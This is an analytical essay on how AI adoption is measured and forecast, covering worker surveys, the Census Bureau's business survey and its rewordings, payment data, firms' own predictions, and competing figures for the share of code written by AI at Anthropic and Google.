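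The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes existing users as "leaning on it more heavily", but the figures give little support to that. Dividing assisted hours by the share of workers who used AI that week gives 15.5% of users' hours in November 2024 and 16.1% in May 2026, so nearly all the growth in assisted hours came from new users. The blog pairs the hours with the share of workers using AI one quarter earlier, 28.2%, which makes the rise in use per person look larger than it was. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the average time users spend with AI at work has been flat.

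The width of the range can shift a milestone's date by years. In 2025 the researchers put the share of hours at between 2.0% and 8.1%, again a factor of about four. If that factor still holds, the 6.3% for May 2026 is the midpoint of a range from roughly 2.5% to 10%. A question might ask when AI will assist 10% of work hours. If the odds keep growing as they have since November 2024, that milestone has already arrived starting from the upper bound, is 20 months away from the midpoint, and is nearly five years away from the lower bound. A question that names the published midpoint as its source avoids this problem, but we then learn less from its answer about the hours themselves.

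### Which tasks people use it for

A worker who uses AI may use it for one part of the job or all of it, so since August 2025 the RPS has asked about tasks. Each worker names their occupation and sees its ten most important tasks according to O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department. The worker then picks the tasks that are part of their job and the ones that generative AI regularly helps with. By May 2026 nearly 14,000 workers had answered.

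Bick and colleagues describe the result as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. The highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The rate is zero for several tasks, such as driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, although some of these rates may rest on as few as 20 people. Even computer and information research scientists, 87% of whom use AI, differ in which parts of the job they use it for.

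These rates measure the share of people who use AI, which can differ from the share of work AI does. If 61% of people who read technical documents use AI to help, they may still do most of the reading themselves. A milestone such as "AI is used for half of all tasks" could therefore mean that half of tasks have some AI users, that most workers use AI for half of tasks, or that AI does half of the work. The first has probably happened, the second is far off, and the survey cannot show whether the third has happened.

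The task data also show that capability predicts adoption poorly in some jobs. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against a predicted 61%, while 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the prediction. Privacy rules may hold the secretaries back. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more tasks than newer users do, which suggests that use per person could still rise as newcomers gain experience. Time per user has not risen so far, however.

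### Other surveys, other rates

Allen cites a review of 16 surveys from around mid-2024, whose estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40%. Some surveyed firms, which tend to report lower use than people do. Surveys of people also differ in which product and period they ask about and whom they count.

Bick and colleagues compared their results with two surveys about ChatGPT alone. The Pew Research Center asked whether people had ever used it, and the polling company YouGov asked about weekly use. Allen cites two surveys of daily AI use at work, one by Gallup and one by Hartley and others. The Hartley survey gives daily use as a share of generative AI users rather than of all workers.

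| Survey | Who counts | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2024 | Adults aged 18–64 | Ever used ChatGPT | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2024 | All adults | ChatGPT at least weekly | 18% |
| Gallup, mid-2025 | Workers | AI daily | 8% |
| RPS, November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for work every workday last week | 12% |
| Hartley and others, December 2025 | Workers who use generative AI | Generative AI daily | 33% |
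| RPS, May 2026 | Adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% |

Much of the variation between surveys disappears when their figures use the same measure. The RPS's 12% of all workers is equivalent to 29% of those who use generative AI at work, not far from Hartley's 33%. In late 2024, the RPS put ChatGPT use in the previous week at 19%, close to YouGov's 18%.

Pew's survey is the best check on the RPS, because Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. The two surveys agreed closely at first, when the RPS estimate of the share who had used ChatGPT was 29%. A later correction for question order raised the RPS's ChatGPT figures by about four points and widened the gap. Growth in ChatGPT use during the six months or more between the surveys could explain the gap, but the comparison is now weaker evidence of the online panel's quality.

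A survey's age limits also affect the measured adoption rate. The RPS leaves out people aged 65 and over, who make up a little over a fifth of American adults. If 30% of them used generative AI, the rate for all adults in May 2026 would be about 55% instead of 62%. A question about whether 60% of "US adults" use generative AI would then resolve differently depending on whether it counted people aged 65 and over.

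A survey question can specify a period clearly but leave the activity undefined. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 16% of US adults had used AI for companionship and 6% did so daily, but it did not define companionship. People who have a simulated partner on a companion app would presumably say yes, while those who chat with ChatGPT when they can't sleep might answer either way. Their answers could also change as such chats become more ordinary, even if they chat no more than before.

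### Company user counts

AI companies publish much larger numbers. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide by December 2024, while the RPS's 19% for weekly use comes to about 40 million Americans aged 18 to 64. The two figures are compatible because most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, but for the same reason an American survey is of little use for checking a global count.

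Companies usually count accounts, while surveys count people. A company may count someone with a personal account and a work account twice, and a couple who share an account once. Adding up the users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude triple-counts anyone who uses all of them.

The count also depends on the period a survey asks about. In the RPS for November 2024, 46.3% of adults used generative AI, but 38.2% had used it in the past week. A weekly count would have left out about one in six users, some of whom a monthly count would have included. A company that switches from reporting weekly users to monthly users can therefore report a higher number even if it has gained no users.

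AI inside other products is harder to count by either method. In late 2024, about 16% of adults in the RPS said they used generative AI built into existing software, such as Microsoft Copilot. A company could count everyone who opens such a feature, or everyone who sees its output. Many of those people wouldn't report in a survey that they use AI, because they don't notice it or don't think of an automatic writing suggestion as AI. Forecasters who write a question about "AI users" should state whether it includes people who only see an AI-written summary above search results.

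### What people can report about themselves

Unlike company logs, surveys can reach people who don't use AI at all. They also cover every product a person uses and record the person's job. Software that sorts chats into tasks usually has only the text to go on. It classes more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that O*NET lists for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. In most jobs, editing is part of a larger task, such as drafting a contract, and the worker knows what that task is.

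Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound, since people can report only the AI use they are aware of. That is right if few people exaggerate their use. Allen suggests that workers may have hidden their AI use in the past, when employers worried about security, and that senior managers may now feel pressure to report it. If workers feel the same pressure, part of the recent growth could come from greater willingness to report AI use.

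The hours question covers only time spent actively using AI, so it can miss work that people delegate to AI, just as a count of prompts can. If someone spends five minutes giving an AI agent a job that then runs all afternoon, that probably counts as five minutes of use.

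## Surveys of firms: how one change of wording nearly doubled the adoption rate

Until late 2025, the official figures on AI use by US firms looked implausibly low. Only 5% to 7% of firms said they used AI, while 35% to 40% of workers said they used it on the job. Then the Census Bureau changed a few words in its survey of firms, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), and the reported adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

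### The old question

Each year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and splits it into six panels. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a response rate of about 16% in the winter of 2023–24, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10% two years later. The bureau weights the answers to match the country's mix of states, sectors and firm sizes, but this doesn't correct the bias that arises if firms that use AI are more willing to answer than similar firms that don't use it.

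From September 2023 the bureau asked firms, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The question covered the previous two weeks and gave examples of AI such as machine learning and voice recognition. Firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". In tests before the launch, most people understood the question, but some were unsure what qualified as AI. Some who worked in finance or accounting didn't know what the rest of the company was doing.

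Bonney and colleagues, most of whom worked at the bureau, acknowledged in their 2024 paper that the answers might leave out trivial uses of AI and AI built into other companies' software. They still thought the figures were valuable because the answers arguably captured more direct and significant use.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) quotes the bureau's account of later interviews with respondents. Some thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others said no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Those who used it for hiring or accounting had arguably answered correctly, since the question was about production. But a service firm that used AI for its clients and said no had misread it. The old figure was therefore low partly because the question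 was limited to production and partly because some respondents misunderstood it.

### The new question

In the survey that began on November 17, 2025, the bureau replaced the wording "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, reports adoption rates of 10% for September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% for November under the new one.

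The increase varied by industry. According to Allen, the rate rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing and by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements would have changed its answer from no to yes, while a consultancy that used it to write reports could have answered yes under the old wording. No single correction factor would therefore work for every industry.

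The bureau began a new series with the new question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the readings in that series and records a second change of wording in October 2026.

| First asked | What the firm was asked about | First reading | Latest or last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% | about 10% |
| November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
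| October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% | 25.0% |

The date-shift formula turns the first jump into time. A rise from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025 gives a growth rate *r* of about 0.5 a year, so the change of wording is worth

[logit(17%) − logit(10%)]/0.5 ≈ 1.2 years

of growth. Up to two months of that could be real growth between September and November, which would leave the wording with a little over a year.

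Suppose someone had asked in September 2025 when AI use would reach 15% of US firms. At that growth rate, the old measure would have reached 15% around August 2026, whereas the new measure was already above 15% when it started.

The formula assumes that both measures grow at the same rate, and so far they have. The new series rose from 17.3% to 24.6% between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, which also gives an *r* of about 0.5. Adoption rose by less than two points between mid-December and early May, so a forecaster might have concluded that it was levelling off, but it then rose by five points over the next five months.

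### Was the change worth it?

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, spoke to a Census economist who had worked on the survey and opposed the change because it meant losing the ability to track how adoption had grown since 2023. Kharazian supports the change. Some critics say the new question counts weaker uses of AI, but Kharazian replies that a massive share of American work happens in back offices, and that AI's effects on productivity will probably start there. He isn't neutral, because Ramp publishes a rival measure of adoption and had argued for nearly a year that the official one was too low. But the bureau's interviews also support changing the question.

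Kharazian goes too far in writing that changing a question makes the earlier data essentially worthless. If the two series grow at the same rate, the old one was still a decent guide to how fast adoption was growing, even though it was a poor guide to the level. But nobody could have known that in November 2025, because finding out took nearly a year of new readings.

A statistical agency can avoid this choice by keeping the old wording for a small random part of the sample. The BTOS got about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025. If a tenth of the respondents had been asked the old question, a rate near 10% would have had a margin of error of about 1.3 points in one survey, and about half a point over six surveys. A year of overlap would have shown the size of the break and whether the two measures moved together.

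### "Super Intelligence"

The second change was a response to an executive order, not to how well people understood the question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the bureau reworded the question from October 19, 2026 because of Executive Order 14434, under which the government calls AI "Super Intelligence". The question now uses the new name, followed by "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI", and has new examples, including data analysis, customer service agents, and marketing, product design or coding with generative "SI".

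The adoption rate hardly moved, going from 24.6% in the last survey before the change to 24.2% and then 25.0%. But the share of firms answering "do not know" has risen to 13.9%, from 10% or 11% in late 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. The steady adoption rate doesn't prove that the rewording had no effect, either, because the fuller list of examples could have prompted some firms to say yes while the unfamiliar name led others not to.

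The bureau includes firms that answer "do not know" in the total. If 25% of firms say yes and 13.9% don't know, then 29% of those that gave a definite answer use AI. Studies based on an older Census survey left out the "do not know" answers, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those from the BTOS.

### What European firms say

In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), some of the researchers behind the Real-Time Population Survey try to work out what the old question missed by comparing it with a European one. The European question comes from a survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and natural language generation, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any business purpose. If they do, it also asks what for.

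About 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production. More use it for marketing and sales (35%) or for organizing business processes (31%).

In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, a higher rate than in any of the European countries except Austria and Sweden. If US firms followed the European pattern, that 7% would imply that about 34% used AI for any purpose. When the bureau later asked about use in any business function, 17% of firms reported it. Starting from the October 2025 production rate of 10% gives an estimate of 45.4%, which is even further from the 17% reported.

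The researchers consider two explanations. The first is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but dropping those firms from the BTOS makes little difference. They give more weight to the second, that the BTOS asks one general question about AI while the European survey lists eight technologies. A manager may answer no when asked about "AI" but yes when asked about "speech recognition". The bureau has twice added more detailed AI questions to the BTOS, covering more technologies or more business functions, and both times it found higher rates than with the general question.

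Allen also suggests that firms in the BTOS may have learned to take its AI questions to be about substantial use. Each firm answers four or five times over a year, so some that answered in November 2025 may have seen the old wording.

The old American question may also have been less narrow than its European counterpart. A European firm that uses AI for marketing can tick a separate box for that use, but an American firm had only one question and may have answered yes because marketing helps it sell its goods. In that case, the 34% estimate from multiplying the American rate by the European ratio would be too high.

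The St. Louis Fed article concludes that the contrast between high use by workers and low use by firms was "mostly illusory". The change of wording shows that a large part of it was, but it raised the firm rate to only half of what the European comparison predicted. The researchers have suggested reasons for the shortfall but have not measured how much each contributes.

### Counting firms or counting jobs

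The headline BTOS rate is weighted by firm, so a café with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. A rate weighted by employment counts each firm in proportion to its workforce, so it gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not the workers use it themselves.

This comparison of the two combines Allen's figures on firms and jobs with Willison's rates, which average six surveys up to early October 2026. The rate for the smallest group below is a simple average of its four size classes.

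| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting each group's rate by its share of firms gives 23% overall, while weighting by its share of jobs gives 34%. The second figure is probably too low, because the bigger firms within each group are likely to use AI more. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an adoption rate of 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

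The 78% in Allen's comparison came from a survey of senior executives and is 60 points above the BTOS's 18%. Weighting the BTOS by employment gives that 32%, which closes only 14 of those points. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as who answers. The bureau emails whichever contact it has for a company, and that person may know little about its use of AI. Executives may know more or feel pressure to report using AI.

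Employment-weighted figures also depend heavily on a small number of large firms. Only about 2% of BTOS responses, roughly 440 per survey, come from firms with 250 or more employees. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data in which AI use by these firms seemed to fall from around 14% to 12%. Under the new question, their rate was about 30% by February 2026 and 41% by October.

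Some surveys weight by neither firms nor jobs. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting company McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output, and 36% of the respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

### Counting payments

Records of firms' payments to AI companies don't depend on how a survey question is worded. The Ramp AI Index is the share of Ramp's business customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. The index was 46.6% in December 2025 and, according to Benaich, 55.9% in September 2026, more than twice the BTOS rate.

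The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, all of them Ramp customers. Companies that choose a newer financial technology provider may well be quicker to try AI too. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the data show this only for Ramp's customers.

Payment data also miss employees who use free tools and firms whose AI comes inside software they already pay for. In December 2025 only 4.3% of businesses in the index paid Google for AI, and Kharazian thinks the index undercounts Google's users because many get Gemini with their office software. The index also includes some doubtful adopters, since any payment above zero counts, even one for a forgotten subscription.

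The two measures differ in level but have grown at about the same speed. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the odds on Ramp's measure also grew at a rate of about 0.5 a year. This is some evidence that each measure tracks a real trend, even if its level is wrong. A forecaster could reasonably use one measure to check the other's growth rate, but not to settle a question about the other's level.

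### Firms as forecasters

The BTOS includes a forecast, because the bureau asks each firm whether it expects to be using AI during the next six months. The survey half a year later shows how many firms are. The forecasts below come from both papers by Bonney and colleagues, and from Allen and Goldschlag. The outcome for 2024 is calculated from Allen's growth rate for the following year.

| When firms answered | Expected use | Actual use |
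|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6.6% by early fall 2024 | about 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% by mid-2025 | about 9% |
| November 2025 | about 21% by May 2026 | 20.6% |
| Spring 2026 | about 22% by fall 2026 | 24.6% |

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compare firms' expectations with outcomes across the whole series up to 2026 and describe a "learning curve". Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to what they expected. In the third quarter of 2023, for example, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the paper. The fall 2026 figures are a reason for caution about the learning curve, because firms' spring expectations were too low by more than two percentage points.

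According to a summary of the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, firms' predictions were on average within two percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. But under the old question, the national rate rose by only about 1.6 points in a typical six months, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have done about as well nationally.

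Firms' expectations have been more useful for spotting turning points. According to Goldschlag, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its earlier trend. Actual use began to grow faster about six months later, at the start of 2025. Someone extending the earlier trend in actual use would have missed this acceleration.

One reason to expect errors is that firms answer yes or no instead of giving a probability. Suppose 80 firms don't use AI and each has a 5% chance of starting within six months. All 80 can sensibly answer no, but an average of four will start. If ten firms each have a 60% chance and all answer yes, an average of six will start. The number of yes answers can therefore be lower or higher than the number of firms that start, even when every firm judges its own chances correctly.

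The change of wording also made some of the firms' forecasts impossible to score. Firms that answered in the summer of 2025 predicted whether they would be using AI in producing goods or services six months later, but by then the bureau had stopped asking about that.

### Writing a question that survives a new wording

The bureau has used three wordings in just over three years, so anyone writing a question about the BTOS rate in 2030 should assume that the wording will change again.

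The question writer should quote the current wording in full, including the examples, and say how the question will be settled if that wording changes. The writer can accept whatever the bureau publishes under the same heading, which guarantees an answer but makes forecasters predict the bureau's decisions as well as firms' behavior. The writer can also cancel the question, which is fair but wastes the forecasts, or use the last reading under the old wording, which may predate the deadline by months. If the bureau runs both wordings side by side, the measured gap can be used to adjust the threshold. Without an overlap, the 2025 jump suggests that 15% on the old question corresponds to about 25% on the new one, but that conversion relies on a single before-and-after comparison.

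Whichever rule the writer chooses must specify what counts as a change. The 2025 rewording altered which uses of AI counted, while the 2026 one altered the name and the examples. A rule that mentions only changes in "definition" would cover the first but leave the second open to dispute. A rule is easier to apply if it covers any change to the text of the question and names a person or panel to decide whether small edits matter.

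The writer also needs to specify the weighting, how to treat "do not know" answers, whether later revisions count, and whether the date refers to the period firms were asked about or to publication. Single readings fluctuate, partly because each survey goes to a different panel. The BTOS rate was 18.9% in late January 2026, 17.5% two weeks later and 18.9% again in early March, so it would have passed a threshold of 18.5%, fallen below it and passed it again in six weeks. An average of six surveys is steadier and includes every panel once.

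These choices can determine how a forecasting question resolves. Suppose forecasters were asked whether AI use among US firms would reach 25% by the end of 2026 according to the BTOS. The reading for the two weeks ending November 1 was 25.0%. The answer is already yes if a single reading is enough, "reach" includes exactly 25.0% and "Super Intelligence" counts as AI. If the question requires an average of six surveys, the figure is 24.1% and the milestone has not yet been reached.

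## Company records and code samples: the share of code written by AI

Estimates of the share of code written by AI can vary widely, even within one company. In the first half of 2026, people at Anthropic put the company's share between 70% and 100%, and Google's engineers have published two figures for the same four weeks, 28.7% and 70.6%. Software companies record nearly every change to their code, so they can estimate the AI share without asking anyone, which should make it easier to settle than a milestone based on a survey.

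### What counts as code written by AI

Google's two figures come from *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI features in the program Google's engineers use to write code. One feature, code completion, suggests the next few words or lines, which the engineer can accept or ignore. The researchers divided the number of characters engineers accepted from AI by the total number they typed, pasted or accepted. This gave 28.7% for four weeks in March 2025, or 70.6% when pasted text was left out of the total. The two figures imply that AI supplied about 29 of every 100 characters, while engineers typed about 12 and pasted about 59.

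Either total is defensible. Pasted code is often old code moved or copied to a new place, so nobody has written it again, but the engineer still added it. Even the larger total excludes whole-file pastes and any paste of 1,000 characters or more.

Both figures also count text when an engineer accepts it, even though the engineer may delete it a minute later. A company can instead count code only once it is merged, meaning accepted into the shared codebase. Programmers usually submit changes in bundles called pull requests, which colleagues review before merging, so the company can count either pull requests or lines. Anthropic's dashboard for business customers counts a merged pull request as made with Claude Code, its coding agent, if the agent wrote even one line of it. If a team merges ten pull requests of 100 lines each, and Claude Code wrote 10 lines in each, the dashboard counts 100%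 of the pull requests as made with Claude Code, although it wrote 10% of the lines.

To find those lines, the dashboard compares merged code with what Claude Code wrote between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. If a developer has changed more than 20% of the code, the dashboard does not attribute it to Claude Code. It also ignores files that other software generates and lines of three characters or fewer. Anthropic describes these rules as deliberately conservative. A company that counted heavily edited code as AI-written would report a higher share from the same records.

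"Written by AI" can also mean different things. With code completion, a person decides what to write and AI finishes the line, whereas an agent can write whole files from a one-sentence request. The Google figures cover only code completion, while a figure for code written "with AI assistance" could include both.

One-off scripts count as generated code but never as merged code. For example, an engineer may ask AI for fifty lines of code to check a result, run them once and throw them away. The share can also cover a single engineer, a team, a product, a company or all the software in the world.

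### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made almost none of these choices clear when he forecast AI's share of code in March 2025. He said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what they wanted and settle the overall design.

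The 90% prediction therefore had to come true by September 2025. That month Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought the prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles still reported the 90% figure as applying to the whole company.

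Ryan Greenblatt tried to settle the matter in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Greenblatt took the prediction to be about Anthropic alone, a generous reading, since it would have looked much worse for software engineering as a whole. Amodei had not given resolution criteria, so Greenblatt wrote them, counting lines of merged code and excluding code that AI produces as training material for other AI. Code that nobody would have written without AI still counted, as long as it was the sort of work employees sometimes do.

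Greenblatt estimated that, by this measure, AI wrote about 50% of the code across Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. Counting all code of any use, including scripts that run once, would probably bring the company's figure closer to 90% than to 50%, but Greenblatt thought this hard to measure and doubted that most listeners had understood Amodei that way. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had not come true.

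An outsider estimated the 50% from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, not from the company's records, and one employee had claimed 90% at a conference. The estimate could be far off, but the verdict doesn't depend on it, because "70, 80, 90%" and "not uniformly" already mean less than 90% across the company.

Greenblatt also estimated how badly the prediction had missed. If "three to six months" means a median of about four and a half months, Amodei was giving the prediction roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Greenblatt, who had expected a miss, claims "a little over 1 bit" of credit against Amodei. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it. Amodei's implied chance of a miss was 35%, so on this simple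 reading Greenblatt's would have been a little over 70%. But Greenblatt never gave a full forecast at the time, so the credit is a guess made with hindsight.

The second half of the prediction is harder to score. Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, so his statement would not be false if that didn't happen. Greenblatt points out that people often repeat the prediction without the "may".

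### Why the headlines ranged from 80% to 100%

Greenblatt expected the 90% milestone to be reached 9 to 15 months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. During that period, Anthropic's staff gave several figures.

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI had written all of his own code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. A company spokesperson said the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Both statements appear in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). "Their" in that headline could mean the engineers' code or the companies', and only the first reading fits the spokesperson's figure. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gives the same range, but for code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could be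 an easier standard to meet.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. A footnote explains that this figure covers only lines merged to production, while the leaders' higher estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. News reports used both figures, as in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. About a week later, according to Fortune (2026), Cherny made a narrower claim at a conference, that the Claude Code product was "100% written by Claude Code".

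| When | Whose figure | Code it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | Merged lines, whole company | about 50% |
| January 2026 | Cherny | Cherny's own code | 100% |
| January 2026 | Cherny | Whole company | "pretty much 100%" |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson | Whole company | 70–90% |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson | Claude Code | about 90% |
| May 2026 | Company records | Lines merged to production | over 80% |
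| By June 2026 | Company leaders | All code, with scripts and experiments | 90% or more |
| June 2026 | Cherny | Claude Code | 100% |

The published figure of "more than 80%" doesn't settle whether Claude's share of merged code had reached 90% by May. Anthropic warns that its records miss some of Claude's work, and that the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically. Suppose Claude wrote 82% of merged lines, people wrote 10%, and other software generated 8%. Claude's share of the lines that a person or Claude wrote would then be 82 ÷ 92, or 89%. If the records also missed a couple of points of Claude's work, the milestone would have been reached. A judge who counted every merged line exactly as recorded would have needed a published figure of at least 90% to rule that the milestone had been met.

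If Greenblatt's 50% was about right, the odds that merged code was written by AI rose from 1 to 4 between October and May, doubling twice in seven months. At the same pace, the recorded share would reach 90% around September 2026, a year after the latest date Amodei gave. This is a rough extrapolation from two figures produced by different methods. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a newer figure from Anthropic, but the 26% is a rating of AI research and development work, not a count of code.

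### Google's 25%, 50% and 75%

Google has released a longer series of figures with less explanation. In October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company (Fortune, 2024). He gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. The figure had reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

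Google had published a figure twice as high four months before the first of these. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that code completion supplied 50% of code characters, with pasted text excluded from the total. A chart combining the June and October figures would suggest that AI's share of Google's code had halved in four months.

Pichai's early figures fit the definition that includes pasted text. They were a little over 25% in October 2024 and about 30% in April 2025, and the engineers' paper gives 28.7% for March 2025. Google may have used this definition to calculate them, but it hasn't confirmed that.

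Google describes the 75% as code generated by AI and approved by engineers. It hasn't disclosed whether it counts characters, lines or pull requests, whether the code has to be merged, how it treats pasted or heavily edited text, or whether the method has stayed the same since 2024. The last omission matters most to a forecaster. The engineers' formula counts suggestions accepted while typing, but agents can edit files directly. Google would have had to extend the formula to cover them, which would have caused a series break partway through the figures.

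The growth rate gives some reason to suspect that Google widened its definition of AI-generated code. The ratio of AI-generated to other new code tripled between October 2024 and autumn 2025, then tripled again in about six months. Better coding agents could also explain the faster growth, since Anthropic's share rose steeply over the same period, but outsiders can't separate the two effects. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls the time scales "pretty impossible to fact-check".

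Semafor also reports that Meta was aiming for a similar share by the middle of 2026. A target like this gives engineers a reason to let AI write more code than a task needs, just as a quota for AI queries gave employees a reason to send pointless ones.

### Measuring from outside

No company's records cover software in general, but surveys of programmers offer one substitute. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). The software company JetBrains got 47% in its 2026 survey (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*).

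Averaging people's estimates can misstate AI's share of all code, even if every estimate is right, because it gives each person equal weight however much code they write. Suppose one programmer writes 100 lines, 10% of them with AI, and another writes 900 lines, 90% of them with AI. The average of their percentages is 50%, but together they wrote 82% of the lines with AI. If the heaviest users of AI also produce the most code, which seems likely, surveys of this kind understate AI's share of the total.

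Another approach is to look at the code itself. Many programmers publish their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and some credit AI in a comment. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a search for such comments that found 82,413 files crediting ChatGPT or one of three other tools. The researchers expected this to be only a fraction of the AI-assisted code on the site. The count would also rise if more programmers started giving credit, even if AI use stayed the same.

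Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, instead trained a classifier to tell AI-written code from human-written code by its style. They used functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each do one job, in the programming language Python. Their human examples were functions from 2018, before AI could write usable code, and some newer ones from standard test sets. To get matching AI examples, they had one LLM describe each human function in plain English and a second LLM write a new function from the description. When applying the classifier to GitHub, they kept only functions in which a programmer had changed more than 80% of the lines at once, which excluded small edits to old code.

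The journal version, Daniotti (2026), covers 5 million functions by about 160,000 programmers in six countries, from 2019 to the end of 2024. Given one AI function and one human function from the test set, the classifier scores the AI one higher 96% of the time. It has an average true-positive rate of 0.95. Because it makes mistakes in both directions, the researchers correct the raw count. If *d* is the share of functions it flags as AI, *t* the share of AI functions it catches and *f* the share of human functions it flags by mistake, then

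AI share = (d − f) ÷ (t − f)

If a detector catches 95% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, and flags 35% of a new batch, the corrected AI share is (35 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), or 29%. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of human-written functions, the corrected share for the same batch would be 33%.

The correction assumes that the classifier performs as well on GitHub code as on the test set. It performs somewhat worse on code from newer LLMs and from real conversations with chatbots, though retraining it on the newer code helps. An aging classifier can therefore make growth in AI's share look slower than it is. In the example above, if AI's true share rises to 50% but the classifier now catches only 80% of AI functions, it flags 45% of all functions, and the old correction turns this into 41%.

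The study estimates that AI wrote 29% of code in the United States at the end of 2024. The share was 23% or 24% in France and Germany, about 20% in India, and lower in Russia and China. New GitHub users relied on AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%. The earlier version of the paper gave 30.1% for the United States, so revisions barely changed the main result.

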